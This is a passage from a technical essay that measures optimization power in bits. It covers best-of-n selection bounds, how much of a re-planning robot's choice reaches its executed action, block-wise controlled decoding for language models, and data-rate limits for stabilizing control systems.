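Even when the count and the outcome give the same rank, the value of a plan at that rank depends on how the plans' values are distributed. The table compares three proposals. The values follow a normal distribution in the first, a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 in the second, and a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 in the third. Under the Pareto distribution, a plan's value exceeds x times the minimum with probability 1/x².

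| Candidates (n) | Normal (standard deviations above the mean) | Uniform (maximum 1) | Pareto (multiples of the minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.909 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.999 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.999999 | 1,772 |

All three columns have the same ranks and therefore the same selection bits and outcome bits. Doubling the number of candidates from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the average value of the best plan by 0.19 standard deviations in the normal case, 0.0005 in the uniform case, and 23 times the minimum in the Pareto case. The Pareto averages depend heavily on a few batches with very high values. In half of all batches of 1,000, the best plan is worth less than 38 times the minimum, although the average is 56 times.

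Experiments with language models had found that the average score rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh shows that, under a condition on the tails, a square root is the most that any method of selection can achieve. If the values under the proposal have a mean of μ, and selection has moved the distribution by D nats, then

average value after selection − μ ≤ σ√(2D).

The values must be sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, the logarithm of the average of e^(λ(value − μ)) must be at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ.

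With 1,000 candidates (5.91 nats) and normal values, the bound is 3.44 standard deviations, close to the actual gain of 3.24. The bound is much looser for uniform values, where it allows a gain of 0.99 but the planner gets 0.50. Because of the square root, large improvements also require very many candidates. Doubling the gain in the normal case, from 3.24 standard deviations to 6.48, takes more than ten billion.

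Inverting the bound gives the smallest divergence that could produce a given gain. This minimum is the value-sensitive measure in bits that does without averaging. A gain of 3.24 standard deviations needs at least 7.6 bits. Best-of-1,000 uses 8.52 bits to achieve it, slightly more than necessary. Shifting the whole normal distribution upwards would achieve the same average with the minimum.

Heavier tails allow larger gains. For values with sub-gamma tails, such as exponentially distributed values, Mroueh's bound has an extra term proportional to D itself. If the exponential distribution has a mean of 1, the best of n has an average value of H_n, which is also its average in outcome nats, and each doubling of a large n adds about 0.69 to both. The Pareto values in the table have infinite variance, so neither bound covers them. Mroueh points out that a better selection algorithm can't break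 the square-root limit, while a starting distribution with heavier tails can raise it. For a planner, changing the proposal may therefore help more than drawing extra candidates from it, if the new proposal sometimes produces an exceptionally good plan.

### Effort and result

One early complaint about Yudkowsky's measure was that it leaves out the number of trials, a common way to judge a search. Yudkowsky answered a related comment by saying that effort was a different thing, which he wasn't trying to measure. Another commenter then compared outputting ten million identical bits with outputting ten million bits that play as a pleasant song. Only two strings solve the first task, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits. A solution to the second scores fewer because far more strings qualify. Yet the second task is much harder to program, while the first takes only a few lines of code.

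Yudkowsky replied that the first task would indeed be harder if you were trying random strings and could learn only whether each one passed. A planner that draws from a fixed proposal is in nearly that situation. If its score is accurate and there are no ties, its count and its corrected outcome bits agree to within a bit, because it can get a better result only by drawing more candidates. The two measures differ when a tuned proposal or luck improves the result without raising the count, or when the planner keeps searching among equally good plans. So the count measures search effort relative to a proposal, while outcome bits measure a result relative to a default.

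The two measures also treat time differently. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* argued that Yudkowsky's measure already implicitly includes the time and resources that computation uses. For example, a humanoid robot that waits half a minute for a better plan will have fallen over by then, which makes the outcome worse but doesn't change the number of selection bits in the plan.

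## How much of the choice reaches the action that is executed

Choosing among 1,000 candidates gives 8.5 bits of selection over whole plans, but a robot that re-plans after every action executes only the first action of each plan it chooses.

### What the first action can carry

By the data-processing inequality, keeping only the first action of a plan can't increase its divergence from the proposal. From any given state, the executed action therefore carries at most as many bits of selection as the whole plan. Motor noise and the physics of the robot's body can reduce that number but not increase it.

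The chain rule gives the size of the loss:

D(plan) = D(first action) + average D(later actions, given the first).

Re-planning from scratch throws away the last term.

A tighter limit holds when the proposal draws every action independently. The chain rule then splits the plan's divergence into H terms, one for each action given those before it. Averaging over the earlier actions cannot increase a term, so the H actions' separate divergences sum to at most the plan's. If the score treats all actions alike, each action's divergence is at most 1/H of the plan's. For 8.52 bits and 20 actions, the limit is 0.43 bits per action.

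### Twenty actions that add up

The following example is an original calculation. A plan has 20 actions, each an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, and its score is their sum, which has a standard deviation of √20, or 4.47. With 1,000 candidates, the average gain is again 3.24 standard deviations, so the chosen plan scores 3.24 × 4.47 = 14.5 on average. Choosing it counts as the usual 8.52 bits of optimization.

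All 20 actions contribute equally on average, so the first action has a mean of 14.5/20 = 0.72. Its variance barely changes. Only a twentieth of it was tied to the sum, and selection shrinks that part to about an eighth of its size, which leaves 0.95 + 0.006 = 0.956. The result is very nearly normal, and the divergence of a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v from a standard normal is

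D = ½(μ² + v − 1 − ln v) nats.

This gives 0.263 nats, or 0.38 bits, which is less than a twentieth of what the plan carries.

The chosen plan beats a new random plan 99.9% of the time, but its first action beats a random action only 70% of the time. In 23% of cases the first action is negative, so it lowers the total. Sampling more candidates hardly improves the first action. A million candidates would raise the plan to 18.5 bits but its first action to only 0.85 bits.

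The table compares ways of acting for 20 steps. The last column is the average sum of the actions that the robot actually executes.

| Method | Draws | Simulated actions | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one plan from 1,000 and execute all of it | 1,000 plans | 20,000 | 14.5 |
| Re-plan at every step with 1,000 fresh 20-action plans | 20,000 plans | 400,000 | 14.5 |
| Choose each action alone from 3 draws | 60 actions | 60 | 16.9 |
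| Choose each action alone from 50 draws | 1,000 actions | 1,000 | 45.0 |

Re-planning uses 20 times as many draws as executing one plan and gains nothing, because this problem has no disturbances and the choice is the same in every new state. The total also varies more, with a standard deviation of 4.4 instead of 1.6. In a chosen plan, stronger later actions tend to make up for a weak first one, but re-planning executes the weak action and then discards the later ones.

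Choosing each action separately does far better because each choice among 50 adds 4.2 bits and all of them reach the robot, for about 85 bits over the 20 steps. From the same 1,000 draws, the robot effectively gets the best of 50²⁰ combinations of actions. Many of these combinations share actions, so they are worth less than 50²⁰ independent plans, but a planner that selected whole plans would still need about 10²³ of them to average 45 points. Separate choices produce more bits per draw, but each bit gains only about 0.5 points, compared with 1.7 for the single plan, as expected when gains grow with the square root of the divergence.

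Planning ahead doesn't help here because each action adds its own value to the total, whatever the other actions are. The best first action is therefore the same for every continuation, and simulating 19 more actions only adds noise to the comparison. The standard deviation of that noise is 4.4 times that of the first action's own contribution. A re-planner could reduce the noise by not simulating actions beyond the twentieth step. Its plans would then get shorter as the end approached, and its total would rise from 14.5 to 24.6.

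### When the first action decides everything

Now suppose that the robot reaches a fork. One path leads to the top of the slope, the other to a drop 15 steps further on, and the robot can't change paths after its first action. Both paths look the same at the start. A planner that scores single actions by their immediate effect will take the wrong path half the time, however many draws it makes. A planner that simulates 20 steps will take the wrong path only if none of its candidates takes the path to the top. With ten candidates, each equally likely to take either path, this happens one time in 1,024.

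If only the path affects the score, the plan carries at most one bit, as in Beirami and colleagues' coin example, and the first action receives all of it. If the later actions also affect the score slightly, for example by changing the robot's speed, the best of 1,000 plans carries the full 8.52 bits. The first action still receives one bit, and re-planning discards the other 7.5, which concerned only speed. Losing nearly 90% of the selection does little harm here, because the remaining bit selects the path, which affects the score most.

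The first action can receive many more bits if it has more than two options. Suppose the robot's first action is to push itself off across a sheet of ice, and the strength of the push explains 99% of the variance in how far it slides. With normal distributions and 1,000 candidates as before, the push carries about 8.4 of the plan's 8.52 bits. It would carry 3.9 bits if it explained half the variance, and 0.38 bits, as in the additive example, if it explained a twentieth. So to work out how much selection reaches the action the robot executes, we need to know how much of the difference between candidates' scores comes from their first actions, as well as n.

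### Candidates whose actions belong together

A proposal can increase the first action's share by making the actions in a plan depend on one another. In the extreme case, each candidate plan repeats one action 20 times. The first action then determines the whole plan and carries all 8.52 bits.

The splines that Howell and colleagues use have a similar effect. Suppose the planner has ten candidates and an additive score over the humanoid's 23 time steps, with one motor command per step for simplicity. If the proposal draws the 23 actions separately, the first action carries 0.07 bits. If it draws three values and holds each for about a third of the plan, the first action carries 0.59 bits. The whole plan carries 2.02 bits in both cases. However, holding the values prevents the planner from finding a plan that needs rapid changes.

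Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning*, made the actions within each candidate sequence depend on one another by drawing them from noise in which slow variations are stronger than fast ones. They did this to explore more widely, since independent actions largely cancel out and leave the robot near where it started. In a task where a simulated humanoid had to stand up, the successful action sequences also consisted mostly of slow variations. The noise and several other changes together let their planner use 2.7 to 22 times fewer samples, so that range doesn't measure the effect of the noise alone.

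### Selecting symbols or whole blocks

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a general version of the additive example. A block has m symbols drawn independently from the same distribution. Each symbol has a reward between 0 and 1, and the block's reward is the average of its symbols' rewards. For a planner, the symbols are actions and the block is a plan. The paper was written with language models in mind, although according to the paper their text satisfies neither the independence assumption nor the additive one.

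If we could reweight probabilities exactly, it wouldn't matter whether we selected symbols or blocks. To get the highest average reward for a given KL divergence, we would multiply each block's probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescale, where a smaller λ selects more strongly. Because the reward is an average over the block's m symbols, this factor splits into one factor per symbol, with mλ in place of λ. Reweighting the symbols separately therefore gives the same distribution. The two methods differ only because the number of draws is finite.

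For best-of-n applied to whole blocks, the paper proves that

P(reward ≥ μ + √(α log n / 2m)) ≤ 1 − (1 − n^(−α))ⁿ,

where μ is the average reward without selection and α is any positive number. As n grows, the right-hand side goes to 0 if α is greater than 1, and to about 63% if α equals 1. So √(log n / 2m) is roughly the largest gain to expect. With 1,000 draws it is 0.42 for blocks of 20 symbols, 0.19 for 100 and 0.06 for 1,000. Turned around, a gain of ε takes at least about e^(2mε²) draws, which grows exponentially with the length of the block. Long blocks are hard to improve because their averages all lie close to μ.

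For selection symbol by symbol, the paper assumes that each reward is either 0 or 1. The best of n draws then has an expected reward of 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ, so a gain of ε takes

n ≥ log(1 − μ − ε) / log(1 − μ)

draws per symbol, however long the sequence is. Suppose we toss fair coins and want 80% heads. Three tosses per position are enough, since they give 87.5% heads on average. Selecting whole blocks takes 169 draws on average to find one with at least 80% heads if the blocks have 20 coins, and about 1.8 billion if they have 100.

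The paper also studies a softer rule, which keeps each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(reward/λ) instead of always keeping the best. The paper bounds how far the result is from exact reweighting, but its proof for blocks contains an algebraic error. Let c be the variance of one symbol's reweighting factor divided by the square of its mean, and let m be the number of symbols in a block. The proof replaces (1 + c)^m − 1 with c^m, which is correct only for m = 1. With c = 0.5 and m = 20, the first expression is about 3,300 and the second is about one millionth. When c is below 1, the published bound therefore implies that longer blocks need fewer draws.

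The paper's conclusion that the number of draws grows exponentially with block length still holds after the correction. It also follows from the log n limit on any choice among n candidates. If exact reweighting moves each symbol by d nats, it moves a block of m symbols by md nats, and choosing among n blocks can move it that far only if n is at least e^(md). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the analysis of long blocks to sequences in which symbols depend on earlier ones, where a fixed amount of selection per symbol also requires log n to grow in proportion to the block length.

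### Scoring a partial plan

Selecting symbol by symbol requires a reward for every symbol, and according to the paper, calculating that many rewards can take a lot of computation. The robot at the fork has a worse problem. Its first step has no informative reward of its own, so it needs an estimate of how well things will eventually turn out after that step. With an accurate estimate, a planner could compare 1,000 first actions directly, and the executed one would carry 8.52 bits even in the additive example.

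*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses such an estimate for text. A "prefix scorer" rates unfinished answers. The program then either adjusts the probability of each next token (a word or part of a word) or draws several short blocks, keeps the best and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues report that selecting in blocks generally gives a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with a tenth of the samples.

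*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compared choosing among complete 256-token responses with choosing 16 tokens at a time, using 1,024 prompts. Choosing among four samples for each 16-token block gave a higher worst-case reward than choosing among 16 complete responses, and generated a quarter as many tokens. This supports the direction the theory predicts but doesn't test its exponential rate. The text programs also keep every block they choose, while a re-planning robot executes only the first action of each plan it chooses.

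A planner can recover some of the discarded selection by reusing the unexecuted part of its plan in the next step's proposal. Pinneri and colleagues do this with some of their best sequences. This also changes the baseline for counting the next step's bits.

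## Adding the bits over repeated re-planning

A robot that takes 20 steps makes 20 choices among n candidates. Multiplying the bits of one choice by 20 gives a valid upper limit on the total if we compare the robot with the right alternative. The proposal from the first step is unsuitable because a planner that reuses old plans keeps changing its proposal. A fixed list of random actions is also unsuitable because each action affects which states the robot reaches next.

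### The same loop without the selecting

The random-pick baseline avoids both problems. With this baseline, we compare two copies of the robot on the same slope, one that keeps the best of its n candidates at every step and one that keeps a candidate at random. The second copy simulates its candidates only so that it takes as long to act as the first. If the draws are independent, a random pick among n has the same distribution as a single draw from the proposal.

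The following argument is an original derivation from standard results. It has four premises:

1. In the same situation, both copies draw from the same proposal. The situation includes anything the planner has stored, such as its last plan, as well as the state of the robot.
2. In the same situation, the same action leads to each possible next state with the same probability, however the planner chose it.
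3. In any situation, keeping the best of n independent draws moves the distribution of the plan by at most log n − (n−1)/n nats.
4. By the chain rule, the average divergences of successive steps add up to the divergence of the whole run.

Take the complete record of a run of T steps, with every state and every chosen plan. Its probability is a long product in which two kinds of factor alternate. One is the probability of choosing that plan in that situation, and the other is the probability that the world then responded as it did. When we divide the planner's product by the baseline's, the second premise makes all the world's factors cancel. If a gust of wind had a 5% chance of pushing the robot sideways, for example, 0.05 appears in both products. Only the choices remain:

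P(record)/Q(record) = product over t of P(plan t | situation t)/Q(plan t | situation t).

Here P is the planner and Q is the baseline. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging under P gives

D(record) = sum over t of the average D(plan t | situation t) ≤ T·(log n − (n−1)/n) nats.

Twenty choices among 1,000 candidates give at most 170 bits. The averages are over the situations the planner reaches, which the baseline may rarely reach. If a run ends when the robot falls, T becomes the planner's average number of steps, so a planner that keeps the robot up longer has a higher limit on its bits.

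The record must include everything that can affect later steps. If the planner re-plans from scratch, the unexecuted part of each plan has no effect on later steps, so we can record only the states and executed actions. Each step then contributes only the bits in its first action. In the earlier example, where plans have 20 actions that add up, the total is 20 × 0.38 = 7.6 bits instead of 170. If the planner reuses its last plan, the unexecuted part carries over into the next proposal, so the record must include whole plans and the limit stays at 170 bits.

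### From the record to the outcome

The record determines every outcome we might care about, including whether the robot reached the top and how long it took. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between an outcome's distributions under the planner and the baseline is at most the divergence between the record's distributions. The limit on the sum therefore applies to every such outcome, whether or not the planner was optimizing for it.

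A second limit concerns single events. In any situation, choosing among n candidates can make a plan at most n times as likely as a random pick would. Multiplying these factors over T steps shows that no record, and so no event, becomes more than n^T times as likely as under the baseline. If the baseline achieves something with probability q and the planner achieves it with probability p, then

T·log₂ n ≥ log₂(p/q).

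This limit needs weaker assumptions than the limit on divergence. It holds for any rule for choosing among the n candidates, and the candidates don't have to be independent or all be fresh draws. It therefore covers predictive sampling, whose tenth candidate is the current plan.

Predictive sampling also produced the figure of almost 10,000 bits for a humanoid that stands still for a minute. This is T·log₂ n for 3,000 choices among ten candidates. It means that selection can make standing at most about 2^10,000 times as likely as it would be if the same loop picked at random. The number of bits the humanoid needs depends on how likely it is to stay standing with random picks. Suppose that with random picks it has an even chance of falling in each second. It then survives a minute with probability 1/2⁶⁰, so a planner that almost always keeps it standing needs at least 60 bits, or 0.02 per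 choice. The count of almost 10,000 bits is more than 160 times this minimum.

The limit quickly weakens as a guarantee against accidents. If the baseline's risk over two steps is one in a million, two choices among 1,000 candidates could make the accident certain. For any run longer than a few steps, n^T is so large that the limit rules out almost nothing.

### The published version, for text

Beirami and colleagues prove the corresponding result for language models that keep the best of n versions of each block of text in turn. If a block has B tokens and the finished answer has |y|, then

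D ≤ E[⌈|y|/B⌉]·(log n − (n−1)/n) nats,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and the average is over answers produced with selection. The proof separates the first block from the rest. The first block contributes at most the single-choice limit, and the remainder of the answer is a shorter case of the same problem, so the argument repeats until the text ends. Beirami and colleagues point out that the origin of the scores doesn't matter for this limit. A useless score has the same limit as a perfect one.

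Nothing has to cancel in this proof, because text has no physical world between one block and the next.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* applies this theorem to RMOD, its own method for selecting text in blocks. With blocks of 16 tokens, it gives limits of 2.87, 9.43, 18.11 and 27.73 nats for 2, 4, 8 and 16 candidates per block. Dividing these by the single-choice formula gives 14.8, 14.8, 15.0 and 15.1 blocks, which fits the maximum answer length of 256 tokens, or 16 blocks. The limits for 256-token blocks fit less well, because the same division gives about 1.6 blocks when each answer should be a single block.

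The theorem helps to explain why choosing among four versions of each block beat choosing among 16 complete answers. Fifteen choices among four allow a divergence of up to 9.4 nats, while one choice among 16 allows up to 1.8. These are upper limits, not measurements, and a large divergence doesn't guarantee a good result. The paper reports an estimated divergence of 336 nats for a model fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on the same two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, but that model's worst-case reward was 0.78, compared with 0.95 for the block method with four candidates.

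### A lock that confirms each digit

A combination lock shows how far the sum of the bits can be from the result. The lock has six wheels with ten digits each, and the planner sets them in order without going back. At each wheel, it draws 44 digits at random and uses an accurate model to predict which ones will make the wheel click. It sets the wheel to one of those digits, or to any of the 44 if none will click.

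All 44 draws for a wheel miss the right digit with probability 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1%. The planner therefore sets each wheel correctly 99% of the time and opens the lock 94% of the time, using 6 × 44 = 264 draws. A planner that drew whole combinations and checked only whether each one opened the lock would need about 2.9 million draws to do as well.

The random-pick baseline opens the lock one time in a million. The table compares four ways of counting the planner's advantage over it.

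| Count | Bits per wheel | Bits for six wheels |
|---|---|---|
| log₂ n | 5.46 | 32.8 |
| Formula for KL divergence | 4.05 | 24.3 |
| Actual KL divergence | 3.21 | 19.3 |
| Outcome bits of an open lock | 3.32 | 19.9 |

The actual divergence is five bits lower than the formula's figure because of ties. The right digit turns up 4.4 times on average among 44 draws, and finding it again adds nothing to the divergence. An open lock scores slightly higher than the actual divergence because the divergence also averages over the 6% of runs that fail.

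The limits also give a minimum number of draws per wheel for a 94% success rate. Under the n^T limit, the minimum is ten. A planner that tried each digit once per wheel would always open the lock with ten draws. Ten independent draws often repeat digits and miss the right one, so they open the lock only 8% of the time. The divergence limit assumes independent draws and is stricter here. Opening the lock 94% of the time instead of one time in a million takes at least 18.5 bits, which requires at least 22 draws per wheel, half the 44 actually needed.

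Now suppose the lock confirms only a complete combination. At each wheel, the planner draws 44 ways of setting all the remaining wheels, picks one that opens the lock if it finds one, uses it to set only the next wheel, and starts again from scratch. It makes the same 264 draws, and log₂ n still adds up to 32.8 bits. But it opens the lock only about once in 17,000 runs, 59 times as often as the baseline, an improvement of 5.9 bits. Using all 264 draws on the first choice and entering the best combination would open the lock more often, about once in 3,800 runs. Re-planning does worse mainly because the planner can find the right combination, set its first digit, and then discard the rest.

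### Why bits add while draws are only summed

When the lock confirms the first digit, it eliminates nine tenths of all combinations, and every later draw starts with the right first digit. If a planner draws whole combinations instead, nine in ten of its draws have the wrong first digit and fail whatever digits follow. Confirming all six digits divides the number of possible combinations by ten six times. These factors multiply, so their logarithms, the bits, add. The planner draws a separate batch for each digit, so the total number of draws is only the sum of the six batches.

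At the most favourable rate of log₂ n bits per choice among n draws, getting 20 bits from a single choice takes about a million draws. Two choices of 10 bits take 1,024 draws each, or 2,048 in total. Four choices of 5 bits take 32 draws each, or 128 in total.

An employer who needs several skills in one person can't divide the search this way. *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*, an essay on choosing people for their skills, counts someone in the top 1/32 of writers as 5 bits of search and a one-in-a-million specialist as about 20. If four skills are unrelated, a person in the top 1/32 at all four is also about one in a million, so finding one means searching about a million candidates. Hiring a different person for each skill takes four searches of about 32 candidates each. The essay notes that requiring more skills in one person makes the search exponentially harder unless the correlation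 between the skills also rises rapidly.

Separate choices help only if the score can distinguish a good beginning from a bad one, as the lock's clicks do perfectly. The robot also has to keep the progress it makes.

### When the sum is too high

Ties reduced the lock's total by five bits. The sum can also exceed the divergence of the outcome when every choice has a clear winner, because a later choice can undo an earlier one. Suppose a target jumps to the right and then back to the left. The planner keeps the strongest rightward push out of ten, then the strongest leftward push out of ten at the next step. If the pushes come from a standard normal distribution, the two choices add up to 4.05 bits. The final position is the sum of the two pushes and averages zero, as it would with two random pushes. The selected pushes vary less than random ones, so the final position still diverges from the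 baseline, but only by about 0.3 bits. If the task was to follow the target, both choices were useful when the planner made them, even though they have almost no effect on where the object ends up.

Different paths can also lead to the same result. Suppose the robot passes 20 posts on its way up the slope and can go either side of each. Going left is a millimetre shorter, and the score takes this into account. With ten candidates at each post, half of them going each way, the planner almost always goes left. These choices carry almost 20 bits, since the planner nearly always takes one particular route out of about a million. But if every route leads to the top, reaching the top carries no bits.

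### A proposal that moves with the plan

Many planners centre each new proposal on the plan they last kept. The limits still hold relative to the random-pick baseline if the baseline also centres each new proposal on the plan it last picked, but they don't hold relative to the original proposal.

An example in which the plan is a single number shows why. The first proposal is a standard normal distribution, and higher numbers score higher. In each round the planner draws ten candidates, keeps the highest and centres the next proposal on it, with the same spread. The best of ten is on average 1.54 above the centre, so after ten rounds the plan has reached about 15.4.

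The random-pick loop also moves its centre, but in no particular direction. After ten rounds, its plan has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √10, or 3.16. The planner's final plan diverges from that distribution by about 17 bits, which is within the limit of 20.2 bits for ten choices. It diverges from the original proposal by about 172 bits, which exceeds both that limit and the looser limit of 33.2 bits given by T·log₂ n.

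This doesn't contradict any theorem, because the derivation requires both copies to use the same proposal in the same situation, and here the planner's proposal moves while the original stays fixed. By the tenth round, the planner's proposal is centred at about 13.8, and that shift alone accounts for about 138 bits before the planner has compared any of the new candidates. For a normal distribution of fixed width, divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, so ten equal steps produce about a hundred times the divergence of one step, although the planner has made only ten times as many choices. Even the random-pick loop diverges from the original proposal by 4.8 bits, although it applies no selection.

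*Multi-Stage Bean Machine Visualization*, an interactive page on the website gwern.net, demonstrates the same process with Francis Galton's bean machine, in which balls fall through rows of pins and pile up in roughly a normal distribution. The page stacks several machines so that the ball that lands furthest to the right becomes the starting point for the next batch. It describes the gain from one stage as growing logarithmically with the number of balls, and the gain from repeated stages as growing linearly. For a fixed total, it finds that the best arrangement has as many stages as possible, with only two balls in each. (For exactly normal values, groups of three do equally well per draw.)

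The next table applies this to the one-number planner, using 100 draws in each row.

| Rounds and candidates | Average final plan | Limit on divergence from random-pick loop (bits) | Standard deviation of random-pick loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round of 100 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 rounds of 10 | 15.4 | 20.2 | 3.2 |
| 50 rounds of 2 | 28.2 | 13.9 | 7.1 |

Fifty choices between two candidates move the plan almost twice as far as ten choices among ten, while using fewer bits. Each round adds new random variation, so more rounds spread the plan out further even in the baseline loop, which has no selection. The square-root limit on gains accounts for this by multiplying the baseline's standard deviation by the square root of the divergence. With a fixed number of candidates per round, both factors grow with the square root of the number of rounds, so their product grows linearly.

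A real planner can't keep gaining at this rate, since a humanoid's plan gets worse if every command keeps increasing. The random-pick baseline is also easy to beat when the planner's proposal moves. The baseline's stored plan drifts at random, so a humanoid that follows it will probably soon fall. The planner can therefore have a large advantage over this baseline even if a simple controller with no search would also have kept the humanoid standing.

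## Bits used up by instability and disturbances

A planner that chooses fifty times a second makes 180,000 choices while keeping a humanoid standing for an hour. Its outcome bits, measured against a fixed default, stop rising once the humanoid is up, but the limit on its selection bits grows with every choice.

The humanoid would fall without the later choices. At every step, small errors grow because standing is unstable, and disturbances such as uneven ground add new ones. The later choices offset both effects, which control theorists have measured in bits.

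### What a measurement is worth

The entropy of a state is the average number of bits we would gain by learning it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A joint that is equally likely to be in any of eight positions has 3 bits of entropy, and a joint whose position is certain has none. Holding a robot steady requires keeping the entropy low, but that isn't enough, since a robot lying on the floor also has low entropy.

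Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared controllers that act without measuring the system (open-loop) with controllers that measure it first (closed-loop). They proved that for a single action

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

The left side is the entropy that a closed-loop controller removes. ΔH_open is the most that any open-loop action can remove. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C, which is how much knowing one reduces the entropy of the other on average. Each bit of information the controller has about the state therefore lets it remove at most one bit of entropy beyond the open-loop maximum.

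Some open-loop actions remove entropy. For example, a spring can pull a joint back to its rest position without a sensor. Touchette and Lloyd's main example is a system where this is impossible. The state is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller can only leave it alone or flip it. Without measuring the state, the controller can't make either value more likely. If it measures first and flips only the 1s, the state is always 0, so one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong 11% of the time, the controller has half a bit of information and removes half a bit of entropy.

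Touchette and Lloyd's later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a proof that shows where the limit comes from. The measurement narrows the possible states, leaving an average entropy of H(X) − I(X; C). The controller then acts like an open-loop controller starting from this smaller set, so it can remove at most ΔH_open more. An observer who doesn't know the measurement is at least as uncertain about the final state, so the limit holds for them too.

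A controller can also waste the information it has. In one of Touchette and Lloyd's examples, the controller measures an error with a noisy sensor and subtracts the reading. If the sensor noise varies as much as the error itself, the reading carries half a bit of information about the error. Subtracting the whole reading replaces the error with sensor noise of the same size, which removes no entropy. The controller would remove the half bit if it subtracted only half the reading.

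The theorem covers one action. For repeated control, Touchette and Lloyd give a version that conditions every term on the controls used so far, so that only new information counts. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis from entropy to general convex cost functions, which suits tasks where large errors matter more than small ones.

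### The rate that instability demands

A linear system multiplies its deviation from the target by a fixed factor, called an eigenvalue (λ), in each of certain directions. Deviations shrink by themselves where |λ| is less than 1 and grow where it is greater than 1.

Suppose a sensor can see the whole state but can send the controller only a limited number of bits per step. Nair and Evans (2005), in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, asked how low this rate can go before no method of coding and control can stabilize the system. The answer is the data-rate theorem. Stabilization needs more than

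Σ log₂|λ| bits per step,

where the sum covers only the unstable eigenvalues. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with a more general version for systems without noise, and Nair and Evans with one for noisy systems. It also reports that the same sum applies to holding a nonlinear system at an equilibrium, with the eigenvalues taken from a linear approximation around that point.

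For a system with eigenvalues 3, 1.5 and 0.8, the sum is 1.58 + 0.58 = 2.17 bits. The third direction requires no bits. The first triples the range of possible errors at every step, so the controller needs log₂ 3 bits just to bring the range back to its previous size.

*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) expresses the minimum rate as a number of messages. It studies a system with one variable, whose error grows by a factor a at each step, and a sensor that sends one of M messages. The smallest M that works is the first whole number greater than a, so a system with a = 2 needs three messages. For any a below 2, one bit per step is enough, which had been an open question when the noise has no upper limit. Kostina and colleagues note that many realistic systems are in this range.

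### The chosen candidate as a message

The next step, from messages to candidates, is an original derivation. Suppose a planner draws its list of n candidates without using the current state. It then observes the state, scores the candidates and keeps one. The state can influence the executed action only through which candidate wins, so the choice acts as a message to the motors, with n possible values. It carries at most log₂ n bits about the state. By the data-rate theorem, the planner can stabilize a linear system only if

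n > product of |λ| over the unstable eigenvalues.

The system with eigenvalues 3, 1.5 and 0.8 needs at least five candidates, because 3 × 1.5 = 4.5.

The quantity that matters here is the index of the winning plan, even though it doesn't measure how good the plan is. A planner that always picked the same position on its list would make no use of its sensors.

Planners that reuse their last plan can still be subject to this limit. The data-rate theorem allows for a controller that remembers every earlier message, and a stored plan built only from earlier choices contains no other information about the state. The limit no longer applies when the proposal depends on the current state. If an engineer centres the proposal on a feedback law that counteracts the measured error, information about the state reaches the motors through the proposal, and one sample may be enough.

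The planner needs more candidates than the product, but that alone is not enough. The theorem assumes that an engineer has chosen the best possible set of n actions, whereas random draws leave uneven gaps. For large n, the nearest of n random inputs is on average about twice as far from the ideal input as the nearest of n evenly spaced ones. The planner also needs a score that ranks the right action highest and a motor strong enough to carry it out.

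For a humanoid, the requirement is small. A rough model is a rigid stick balanced on its end with its mass one metre up. If the planner chooses every 20 milliseconds, the stick's lean grows by about 6.5% between choices, and by the data-rate theorem, keeping it upright takes at least 0.09 bits per choice. Choosing among ten candidates provides up to 3.32 bits. Over a minute, the stick needs about 270 bits, and the choices provide up to almost 10,000. If the planner chose only twice a second, the lean would grow by a factor of 4.8 between choices, and the planner would need at least five candidates.

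### A state that doubles

A system with one variable shows what happens to the other bits. At each step the error x doubles, the planner adds an input u, and a disturbance arrives:

x′ = 2x + u + disturbance.

The disturbance can fall anywhere in an interval of width w. The planner chooses among n evenly spaced inputs, which cover the range it might need. Let W be the width of the interval that contains x. The n inputs divide this interval into n parts, and the planner picks the input that brings the centre of the current part to zero. That part has width W/n and doubles to 2W/n, and then the disturbance widens it by w. So

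W′ = 2W/n + w,

and the width settles where W′ = W, which gives

W = w/(1 − 2/n).

Kostina and colleagues derive the same kind of formula for one-bit control of systems with a < 2, and state that no controller can achieve a smaller bound with one bit. With n = 2, the width keeps growing, because the choice exactly offsets the doubling and each disturbance adds another w.

The table follows the bits of each choice once the width has settled. A doubling of the width costs one bit.

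| Inputs (n) | Bits per choice (log₂ n) | Steady width | Bits that offset the doubling | Bits that the disturbance cancels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.58 | 3w | 1 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2w | 1 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 1.33w | 1 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 1.002w | 1 | 8.97 |

With 1,000 inputs the planner could place the state within a width of 0.002w, but the next disturbance spreads it over 1.002w, because no choice of input can counteract a disturbance that hasn't happened yet. Going from four inputs to 1,000 uses eight more bits at every step and halves the steady width, which is a one-time gain of one bit.

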